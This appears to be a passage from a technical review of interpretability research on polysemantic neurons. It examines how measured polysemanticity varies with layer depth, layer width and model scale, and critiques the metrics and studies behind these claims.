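The 1.7% and 90% figures cannot be compared because they come from different models and differ in what was counted, who judged it and the threshold for passing. The figures are also a poor measure of progress over time. Human raters produced the 35% figure for ordinary transformers in 2022, and a year later GPT-4 produced the 1.7% figure for another ordinary transformer.

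Subtracting either figure from 100% does not give the share of polysemantic neurons. The 98.3% that failed the 2023 test include neurons that have one meaning but that GPT-4 described badly, and the 90% in Qwen3-32B may include poles with a weak or rare second meaning. To measure the difference between the two models, researchers would have to sample neurons at random from both, count the poles in the same way, and test the descriptions on the same kinds of text.

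## How polysemanticity varies with layer depth

Average polysemanticity over a whole network can hide large differences between layers. Researchers have mostly found more polysemantic neurons in the later layers of image classifiers, but the clearest examples in language models come from early layers. The evidence for both patterns is limited.

### Later layers of InceptionV1

Elhage and colleagues report that the share of polysemantic neurons in InceptionV1 rises with depth, but do not give the share for any layer. They suggest this is because later layers detect rarer things. Early layers detect edges, which appear in almost every picture, while a later neuron detects floppy ears, which seldom appear.

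In their toy models, rare features are the ones that end up sharing neurons. One small network had to compute the absolute values of 100 features with only 40 neurons. The researchers trained versions of it on features that appeared less and less often:

| Chance that a feature is present | Neurons after training |
|---|---|
| 100% or 30% | All monosemantic |
| 10% | A few slightly polysemantic |
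| 3% | A small number highly polysemantic |
| 1% | More of them polysemantic |
| 0.1% | All highly polysemantic |

Feature rarity alone can therefore make monosemantic neurons polysemantic. It may explain the trend in InceptionV1, but that depends on how rare the features in each layer are, which Elhage and colleagues list as an open question.

The observation may also need revising. It dates from 2022, when researchers still regarded the cat-and-car neuron, which is in the later half of InceptionV1, as a clear mixture. If Cammarata is right that many such neurons detect shapes or poses, the true rise in polysemanticity is smaller, and it looked larger partly because what later neurons detect is hard to name.

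### How the Polysemanticity Index works

Gupta and Kumar (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, measured the trend in ResNet-50. For each channel, they collected the 50 image patches with the highest activations and turned each patch into a vector with CLIP. They then grouped the vectors into two to five clusters and computed three scores.

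The separability score S measures how well the patches split into clusters. If a patch has an average distance a from the other patches in its own cluster and b from patches in the nearest other cluster, its silhouette value is (b − a) / max(a, b). For example, if a = 0.2 and b = 0.5, the value is 0.6. S is the average silhouette value over all 50 patches, using the number of clusters that makes this average highest.

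The alignment score Q measures how closely the clusters match the class labels of the pictures. It is 1 for a perfect match and 0 if a patch's cluster gives no information about its class.

The distinctness score D measures how clearly a text describes each cluster. Gupta and Kumar compared each cluster's average vector with CLIP's vectors for 1,602 short texts and subtracted the second-highest similarity from the highest. D is the average of these gaps.

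All three scores can be above zero by chance. The researchers therefore recomputed each one 20 times on randomized data, which gave a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and converted the real score X into

X̂ = 1 / (1 + e^−z), where z = (X − μ) / σ

A score at chance level becomes 0.5, and a score two standard deviations above chance becomes 0.88. The Polysemanticity Index (PSI) is the product Ŝ · Q̂ · D̂, so a neuron at chance level on all three scores has a PSI of 0.125, and one that is two standard deviations above chance on all three has a PSI of 0.68.

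### The last two stages of ResNet-50

ResNet-50 arranges its layers in four stages, and Gupta and Kumar compared the last two. The median PSI in the fourth stage was higher than the 75th percentile in the third. This table shows the probability that a real neuron scores higher than a randomized one:

| Score | Randomized comparison | Third stage | Fourth stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | Patch vectors after a random rotation | 0.960 | 1.000 |
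| Q | Shuffled cluster labels | 0.890 | 0.934 |
| D | Unrelated or shuffled texts | 0.820 | 0.874 |
| PSI | All three | 0.940 | 0.987 |

The near-perfect result for S is hard to reconcile with the method as described. Rotation doesn't change the distances between vectors, so the rotated patches should have the same silhouette values as the originals, and Ŝ should be about 0.5 for every neuron. Either the calculation differed from the description, or the formula magnified tiny differences between clustering runs by dividing them by a standard deviation close to zero.

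Q and D have a different problem. Both should rise with depth even if polysemanticity does not. Suppose a neuron in the third stage responds to stripes and rust. These are unrelated, but striped and rusty things belong to many classes, so Q would be low. A neuron in the fourth stage that responds to terriers and spaniels would have a high Q, although its two triggers are closely related. D doesn't correct for this because it never compares the clusters. Two clusters that both match the text "dog" could each have a large gap.

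Gupta and Kumar's examples fit this concern. The high-scoring neurons in the third stage respond to things like fur, stripes and latticework, and those in the fourth respond to dog faces, car wheels and bird wings. The later neurons detect things that are easier to name, but that does not make them more mixed.

The index is also unstable for individual neurons. The ranking based on 40 patches per neuron instead of 50 had a correlation of only 0.42 with the original. D scores computed with another version of CLIP's text encoder had a correlation of 0.21 with the first set. This noise would not by itself create a difference between two stages, but it makes the index a poor guide to which neurons are polysemantic.

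### Patch swaps

Gupta and Kumar also tested whether a patch's cluster affects a neuron's activation. They chose ten neurons with a high PSI from the fourth stage, took pictures that activated them, and replaced the patch that activated each neuron most. A patch from the same cluster raised the neuron's activation by an average of 0.15, relative to its typical range. A patch from the neuron's other cluster lowered it, as did a patch from an unrelated neuron. Inserting a patch from the same cluster elsewhere in the picture had almost no effect.

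The drop for patches from the other cluster is surprising. These patches were also among the 50 that activated the neuron most, so a neuron with two strong triggers should respond well to either. Perhaps the other cluster activates the neuron less, or perhaps pasting a patch into unsuitable surroundings weakens the response. Either way, the experiment is better evidence that the neuron distinguishes the clusters than that it has two unrelated meanings. It also provides no evidence about the depth trend, because all ten neurons came from the same stage.

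### Phrases in early layers, contexts in the middle

For language models, Elhage and colleagues describe neurons in the first MLP layer as often "extremely polysemantic", again based on their experience and without figures. They suggest that this layer may have to distinguish between meanings of the same token, such as "die" in English, German, Dutch or Afrikaans. Each combination of a token and a language is rare, so their toy models would predict many polysemantic neurons.

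They thus use the rarity of features to explain polysemanticity both late in a vision model and early in a language model. These explanations are compatible, since rare features could occur at different depths in different networks. But until someone measures how rare the features in each layer are, the explanation could fit almost any trend.

Gurnee and colleagues suggest that early layers contain polysemantic neurons because these layers have to reassemble tokens into words and phrases, which are too numerous for each to have its own neuron. "Harvard", for example, is a single token after a space but is otherwise split into "Har" and "vard". Their examples of neurons that respond to a mix of phrases came from early layers, including layers 1 to 3 of the 16-layer Pythia 1B.

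The search for phrase neurons excluded layer 0 because MLP neurons in that layer of Pythia receive only the current token. This also limits the explanation by Elhage and colleagues, since a neuron without access to the surrounding text cannot distinguish the German "die" from the English one.

Gurnee and colleagues conclude from the large input weights and strongly negative biases in early layers that the first quarter of MLP layers uses substantially more superposition than the rest. Usefully, this evidence does not depend on which phrases the researchers chose. However, a neuron that detects only one phrase also needs a negative bias, so the weights and biases suggest that early neurons detect combinations of tokens but do not show how many combinations each one detects.

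The neurons that seem to respond to a single context, such as French text, patent documents, or code in the programming language Go, were mostly in middle layers. Many programming languages use the keyword "return", but neuron 3108 in layer 6 of Pythia 1B fires on it only in Go. Setting such a neuron to zero made the model's predictions worse mainly in that neuron's context. The labels are approximate, since the French neuron also fires on French names in other text, and many of the code neurons don't fire in comments.

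This comparison between early and middle layers is not entirely fair, because Gurnee and colleagues looked for different features in each. They found polysemantic neurons when they looked for phrases in early layers, and dedicated neurons when they looked for contexts in middle layers. A middle layer could contain a few hundred context neurons and thousands of polysemantic ones that none of the probes picked out. For a proper comparison, researchers would have to test randomly chosen neurons from each layer in the same way.

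### Early neurons for single words

Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, found many clean neurons in the early layers of OPT, a family of models from Meta. OPT uses the ReLU activation function, so a neuron either outputs zero or fires. Voita and colleagues counted a neuron as a token detector if it met two conditions:

- It fires at least 95% of the time when one of its tokens is present, and it has at most five such tokens.
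- These tokens account for at least 95% of all its firings.

This is a much stricter test than reading top-activating examples, because it counts every firing, however weak. A neuron that fires on both "title" and "weather" could still pass, but most neurons that passed fired on forms of one word. One neuron in the largest model (66 billion parameters) fires on "school", "schools", "schooling" and a few variants with different capitalization or spacing.

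The neurons' effects on the model's output also fit their labels. A neuron that detects "weather" makes words such as "patterns" and "conditions" more likely and "weather" itself less likely. More than 80% of the token detectors lower the probability of the token that triggered them, which probably helps the model replace information about the current word with a prediction of the next.

Voita and colleagues think early layers can dedicate neurons to simple patterns because text contains a limited number of them. Later layers have to represent fine-grained meanings, and there are too many for each to have its own neuron. This explanation is nearly the opposite of the one for mixed neurons in early layers.

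The two findings conflict less than their explanations do. OPT's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so a large model has enough neurons to give many of them their own neuron. But those tokens could form 2.5 billion pairs, and even if only a small fraction occur, most of those that do cannot have their own neuron. Early layers may therefore have dedicated neurons for common words and polysemantic neurons for phrases, although Voita and colleagues also found some neurons specialized for two- and three-token sequences.

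Token detectors are also a small minority. The largest OPT model has 5,351 of them, but roughly 1.2 million neurons in the first half of its layers, so fewer than 1 in 200 passed the test. The others are not necessarily polysemantic, since a neuron that detects French text or verbs would also fail.

In some layers of the largest model, over 70% of the neurons never fired across more than 20 million tokens of varied text. Nearly all these "dead" neurons were in the first half of the network, which complicates comparisons of polysemanticity across layers. Suppose that 70% of an early layer's neurons never fire, 20% are polysemantic and 10% are monosemantic. Polysemantic neurons then make up 20% of the layer but 67% of the neurons that fire. In a later layer without dead neurons, the two figures would be the same.

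### Why explanation scores fall with depth

The explanation scores that Bills and colleagues computed for GPT-2 XL fall in deeper layers, as Atkinson and Feucht note. This seems to contradict the view that polysemantic neurons are more common in early layers. OpenAI suggests that later layers may be harder to explain, and that this could be why the method works poorly on larger models.

But the score does not measure how many meanings a neuron has, so it could fall with depth even if later neurons were less polysemantic. An early neuron that fires on "title", "weather" and "school" could score well, because an explanation that lists those words would predict when it fires. A late neuron that fires when a writer is about to concede a point has one meaning, but it could score poorly because GPT-4 might not recognize the pattern.

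If an early neuron fired equally often on 100 unrelated phrases and its description covered three of them, its score would be only about √(3/100), or 0.17, so a layer full of such neurons would have a very low average. The higher scores in the earliest layers therefore suggest that many neurons there respond to something simpler, which fits the token detectors in OPT. But the average had already fallen to 0.147 by layer 10 of 48, in the first quarter of the network, so early layers could also contain many mixed neurons.

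SASC, another method described by Atkinson and Feucht, helps to separate the two causes. Developed by Chandan Singh, Aliyah Hsu and colleagues, it uses a language model to summarize the short phrases that most excite a unit and then write new text to match the summary. The score is how much the new text increases the unit's activation. The researchers applied SASC to BERT, scoring directions from a sparse dictionary, a forerunner of sparse autoencoders, instead of neurons. These directions should be less mixed than neurons, yet their scores also fell in later layers.

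This suggests that later units are harder to describe even when polysemanticity is less of a problem. The short phrases may add to the difficulty, because a unit that depends on a whole paragraph would respond weakly to a few words. The falling scores in GPT-2 XL are therefore poor evidence that polysemanticity rises with depth, and they are also weak evidence against mixtures in early layers.

### Layers in newer models

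More recent work on language models gives some indirect support to the idea that neurons in later layers are less polysemantic. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that most of the close matches between transcoder features and single neurons occur in later layers. In Ait Hou and Hwa's comparison, a shared word also had less influence relative to a shared meaning in later layers. NeuronScope, by contrast, found a similar number of groups per neuron in all the layers of Llama-3.1-8B that it covered, but the number of groups is not a reliable count of a neuron's meanings.

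Cammarata's audits cover whole models, but they still limit how strong a depth trend could be. In the estimate for Qwen3-32B that Mowshowitz quotes, roughly 10% of neuron poles do not have one main job. If the audit sampled all layers evenly and all of these poles were in the first quarter of the network, they would make up 40% of the poles there, and the other 60% would still have one main job. So if the audit's standard is sound, most early neurons in this model cannot be "extremely polysemantic".

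The audit of GPT-2 XL could test the trend directly. It covered 500 neurons, or about ten per layer, which is too few to compare single layers. But a difference of more than about eight percentage points between the first and second halves of the network would probably not be due to chance.

### More concepts, or concepts that are harder to name

Reassembling tokens is the best-supported explanation for the early mixtures in language models, because it predicts that the triggers should be short phrases rather than topics or writing styles, as Gurnee and colleagues found. Researchers could test this explanation further by training two otherwise identical models, one with whole words as tokens and one with smaller pieces. If the explanation is right, the second should have more mixed neurons in its early layers.

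Even if later layers of a vision model represent more concepts, as is often suggested, their neurons need not be more polysemantic, because later layers often have more neurons too. In ResNet-50, the third stage outputs 1,024 channels and the fourth outputs 2,048, so the number of concepts would have to more than double between them before each channel had to represent more.

The difficulty of naming concepts can distort the trend. Explanation scores make later neurons look more polysemantic because abstract concepts are hard to describe. The Polysemanticity Index makes earlier neurons look less polysemantic because it can hardly detect a mixture of two textures that have no class labels.

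Artificial mixtures of two unrelated neurons could show how easily judges find common threads, and they could also measure this distortion. Researchers would build mixtures separately at each depth and check how often the judge recognizes them. Suppose the judge recognizes 45% of the artificial mixtures in an early layer and 90% in a late one, and never mistakes a clean neuron for a mixture. If it then flagged 10% of real neurons in the early layer and 20% in the late one, the true share of polysemantic neurons would be about 22% in both.

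## How polysemanticity varies with width and model scale

Measurements so far are inconsistent on whether wider layers and larger models have fewer polysemantic neurons. If features share neurons because neurons are scarce, a wider layer trained on the same data should have fewer, although the theory does not predict a decline in every case. The seven Pythia language models that Gurnee and colleagues studied range from about 12,000 to about 524,000 neurons, so a strong effect should be visible among them.

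### Three features and two neurons

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, worked out how a small network should divide its neurons among features. Each feature i has a vector Wᵢ with one entry per neuron, which determines how much the feature adds to each neuron's input. They define the feature's capacity as

Cᵢ = (Wᵢ·Wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)²

The sum includes the feature itself, so the capacity is 1 if its vector is perpendicular to all the others, and lower if it overlaps with them. A feature that the network ignores has a capacity of 0. The capacities add up to at most the number of neurons.

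The network has to square each feature and add up the results. Each neuron squares its input, and the output is the sum of the neurons plus a constant. With three equally important features and two neurons, the network could represent features A and B with one neuron each and leave out C. It could also represent all three as vectors 120 degrees apart. If the vectors have length 1, the dot product of any two is −1/2, which squares to 1/4, so each feature has a capacity of 1 / (1 + 1/4 + 1/4), or 2/3.

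If every feature that is present has a strength of 1, the outputs (without the constant) are:

| Features present | Correct output | A and B have a neuron each | All three share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Sharing gives the right answer when a feature appears alone and the wrong one when two appear together, so it works best for rare features. The loss formula that Scherlis and colleagues derive makes this precise. The next table applies it to features that are usually zero and otherwise have a fixed positive or negative strength, which is larger for rarer features so that their variance stays at 1:

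| How often each feature is present | Average error, C ignored | Average error, all three share |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the time | 1 | 1.5 |
| A third of the time | 2 | 2 |
| A tenth of the time | 9 | 2.7 |
| One time in 100 | 99 | 3.0 |

When a network has two neurons for three features, sharing neurons between features is better once each feature is present less than a third of the time. With a third neuron, the network could represent all three features without error and would gain nothing from sharing.

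Capacity counts dimensions rather than neurons. Rotating all the vectors together doesn't change the capacities or, in this network, the output. A feature with a capacity of 1 therefore has a dimension to itself, but not necessarily a neuron.

### Wider layers can also learn more features

Scherlis and colleagues found that when features differ in importance, the best solution gives the most important ones a full dimension each, makes less important ones share dimensions, and leaves out the rest. Adding neurons gives some of the sharing features their own dimension, but it also makes room for features previously left out, which usually share dimensions at first.

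Whether sharing declines overall depends on how many features remain to be learned. In an invented case, the second feature is half as important as the first, the third is a third as important, and so on, and each is present about one time in 11. Their formula then gives the following shares of the layer's dimensions to features that do not share:

| Neurons in the layer | 3,000 features in total | Unlimited features |
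|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50% | 50% |
| 2,000 | 55% | 50% |
| 3,000 | 100% | 50% |

If there are only 3,000 features, they stop sharing neurons once the layer has 3,000 neurons. But if there are always more features to learn, half of the layer is shared between features at any width.

Natural language is probably closer to the second case at present model sizes, because there are so many people, places and phrases to represent. This makes the capacity explanation hard to test by comparing model sizes. A clear decline in polysemanticity with size would support it, but a flat trend would not refute it.

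### Sharing by chance

Lecomte and colleagues argue in *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (2024) that polysemantic neurons can arise even when a network has enough neurons for every feature. Because a network starts training with random weights, two features may happen to begin on the same neuron, and training can then strengthen the overlap instead of removing it.

Features can share a neuron by chance even when neurons are not scarce. If each of n features starts on one of m neurons at random, the average number of pairs that share a neuron is n(n − 1) / (2m). For 100 features, that is about 50 pairs with 100 neurons, five with 1,000 and 0.5 with 10,000. Adding neurons therefore keeps reducing overlap long after they outnumber the features. But if the number of features grows in proportion to the number of neurons, the share of neurons with more than one feature stays about the same.

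The size of this effect in real networks is uncertain. In the toy experiments, two features never appear in the same input, so sharing a neuron barely increases the loss. Real features sometimes occur together, which creates pressure during training to separate them. Features that almost never occur together, such as citations and Korean text, could still plausibly share a neuron by chance.

### Explanation scores fall in larger models

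Bills and colleagues found that average explanation scores fall as the language model under study gets larger. Taken at face value, this suggests that neurons in larger models are more polysemantic.

The score could also fall in larger models because their neurons respond to narrower sets of inputs. Suppose a small model has one neuron for words in capital letters, while a larger model has four neurons that each respond to a different quarter of those words, such as abbreviations or constants in code. If GPT-4 describes all five neurons as "words in capitals", the explanation has a correlation close to 1 with the activations of the small model's neuron, but only about √(1/4), or 0.5, with those of each neuron in the larger model.

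Larger models also have more layers, and scores were already lower in deeper layers. The drop in scores with model size is therefore good evidence that the 2023 method worked less well on larger models, but weak evidence about how many meanings their neurons have.

### Single neurons across seven Pythia models

Gurnee and colleagues also used their sparse probes to compare models of different sizes. For each property of text, they gradually reduced the number of neurons a probe could use from 256 to one. If a model has a neuron dedicated to the property, the one-neuron probe should do almost as well as the 256-neuron probe.

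On average, it took fewer neurons to predict a property in larger models, but this varied by property. Programming languages and facts about people became easier to predict from a few neurons as models grew, while the predictability of parts of speech and compound words hardly changed. Some of the simplest properties of the text itself seemed to take the fewest neurons to predict in the smallest models.

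Gurnee and colleagues offer two explanations for why neurons differ between small and large models. Larger models may learn rarer features, so that a fact or programming language gets its own neuron only in a large enough model, while even small models learn parts of speech. Larger models may also split one broad neuron into several narrow ones. If three neurons each detect a different third of the words in capitals, the best single neuron has perfect precision but a recall of one third, so its F1 score is only 0.5. A probe would then need more neurons to detect words in capitals in the larger model, even though none of those neurons is polysemantic.

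Researchers can distinguish splitting from superposition by checking which neurons fire together. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons for particular kinds of athlete. If "athlete" is split among these neurons, only one should fire for each athlete, whereas superposition would require several to fire at once.

The result for compound words is the most relevant to whether a shortage of neurons causes the mixing, because mixed neurons in early layers represent compound words. Even the largest of the seven models has far too few neurons to give each phrase its own, and there may be more features than neurons at any scale. So even if a shortage does cause the mixing, a model with over 40 times as many neurons may not use far fewer of them per phrase.

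The improvement for other properties is also hard to interpret, because the researchers reported the best result from any layer. A larger model has more neurons, so its best match would improve even if the typical neuron were just as mixed as in a smaller model. If each neuron had a 1 in 100,000 chance of matching a given property well, a model with 12,000 neurons would contain such a neuron about 11% of the time, and a model with 524,000 neurons over 99% of the time.

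Switching off one French neuron raised the loss on French text by 8% in the 70-million-parameter model, but by only 0.2% in the largest model, which has 6.9 billion parameters. The effect was 40 times smaller in a model with roughly 43 times as many neurons. The two ratios may be close by coincidence, but they fit the idea that larger models divide the same work among more neurons. The result does not show whether those neurons have fewer meanings.

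### Human trials on vision models

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) measured interpretability with human participants instead of a language model. Participants saw images that activated a unit strongly and others that activated it weakly, then guessed which of two new images would activate it more. Across nine vision models, units were no easier to predict in larger models or in models trained on more data. None was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet (InceptionV1), from 2014.

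This is better evidence about how easily people can understand a unit than about how many meanings it has. If the example images include cats and cars, a participant can correctly choose a new picture of a car without knowing what connects cars to cats. The nine models also differ in architecture, so a harmful design change could hide a benefit from size.

Cammarata reports a different result from retraining InceptionV1 with an improved architecture but the same size and training data. He found 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original. If he is right, a shortage of neurons cannot have been the main problem in that layer, since their number did not increase.

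This seems to conflict with the human trials, because the later vision models in those trials generally also had improved architectures. The results may differ because Cammarata's percentage covers only the last layer, where the original model was worst, or because he judged the neurons himself and could examine them for longer than participants in a quick guessing task. Running the same guessing task on his original and improved networks would help settle this.

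He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. All were broadly interpretable, but the smaller ones had coarser neurons. This is a fairly direct challenge to the superposition hypothesis, under which small networks should mix unrelated features the most because they have the greatest shortage of neurons.

The strength of the challenge depends on how Cammarata changed the model's size. If he changed only the number of channels in each layer, the experiment is close to a pure test of width, but if he also added layers, some of the difference could come from depth. The result also depends on whether the person judging the neurons can distinguish broad concepts from mixtures. One person might see a neuron for "vehicles and large machines" as representing a broad concept, while another might see two loosely related ones.

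### Narrower neurons in larger language models

Cammarata extends this picture to language models, saying in a passage Mowshowitz quotes that "bigger models learn narrower neurons" and that these are easier to recognize. A narrower neuron isn't necessarily less polysemantic, though, since a neuron for dogs is narrower than one for all animals but both have a single meaning.

His evidence for very large models is mostly unpublished. He says that dense models, which use all their neurons for every token, and mixture-of-experts models seem "roughly similar", and that his team found similar results in models with trillions of parameters, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion (Mowshowitz, *On Kimi K3*). The essay gives approximate percentages for Qwen3-32B and refers readers to the companion paper by Tigges and colleagues for more detail on the larger models. But that paper's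 abstract reports results for only one model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which has less than a fiftieth as many parameters as Kimi K3.

According to the Hindustan Times, it is too early to tell whether Cammarata's approach will work for the millions of neurons in frontier models. Goodfire has a different technique, which uses probes to read concepts from a model's activations. Booth reports in *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* that Goodfire is "betting" that larger models represent concepts more cleanly, but had tested the technique only on models about 1/300th the size of frontier systems. Even if Goodfire is right, clean concepts could be spread over many neurons that each have several meanings.

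### What else changes with model size

None of these studies isolates the effect of width in a language model. They differ in what changed along with the number of neurons:

| Comparison | What changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bills and colleagues | Model size, including depth | Explanation scores fell |
| Gurnee and colleagues | Width and depth, with the same training text | Some features gained a neuron, some probably split, and many did not change |
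| Zimmermann and colleagues | Size, architecture and training data | No improvement |
| Cammarata, improved InceptionV1 | Architecture only | Last layer went from almost no clear neurons to nearly all |
| Cammarata, InceptionV1 at different sizes | Size, over a 300-fold range | Clear at every size, but coarser in small versions |
| Cammarata, large language models | Nearly everything | "Roughly similar" |

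Differences in depth alone can make the share of polysemantic neurons vary with model scale. Suppose half of the neurons in a model's first three layers are polysemantic, compared with 10% in every later layer. If all layers are equally wide, 30% of all neurons would be polysemantic in a six-layer model but about 14% in a 32-layer model, even though no layer is wider. Comparing layers at the same relative depth would not fully solve this, because a quarter of the way through is within the first three layers of the smaller model but past them in the larger one.

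Training data can increase or decrease polysemanticity. A model trained on more languages has more features to represent, which could lead more features to share neurons, but more text about each language could help the model learn finer distinctions. Anthropic's comparison of SoLU and ordinary transformers showed that the activation function also matters. Newer models often use gated neurons, and researchers may count the two poles of each neuron separately.

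Improvements in tools can also be mistaken for an effect of scale. The estimate for GPT-2 XL rose from 1.7% to about 70% when the tools and the criterion changed but the model did not. An old result for a small model and a new one for a large model could therefore differ greatly even if the two models were equally polysemantic. Using the same tool for both removes this problem but creates another if the tool works less well on the larger model's concepts.

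The measured trend also depends on how strictly a single meaning is defined. If Cammarata's standard is as loose as Nanda thinks, and about 90% of neuron poles in a medium-sized model already pass it, a larger model has little room to score higher. "Roughly similar" results could then mean that size does not matter, or that the test is too lenient to detect a difference.

Mixture-of-experts models could help test whether polysemanticity depends on the total number of neurons or on the number active for each token, because adding experts increases the total and can leave the active number unchanged. If the total matters, a model with more experts should have fewer polysemantic neurons. If only the active neurons matter, adding experts should make little difference. Comparing Kimi K3 with a dense Qwen model cannot answer this question because the models differ in too many other ways.

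A direct test of width would train several models with the same depth, data and activation function, but different numbers of neurons per layer. Judges would examine random neurons without knowing which model each came from. They would need about 430 neurons from each model to reliably detect a fall from 10% to 5%.

The researchers could also match neurons between the wide and narrow models. When several neurons in the wide model correspond to one in the narrow model, Cammarata's explanation predicts that they respond to related things, such as sports cars and family cars. Superposition predicts that many respond to unrelated things that rarely occur together. Repeating the training with different random seeds would show how many of these combinations arise by chance.
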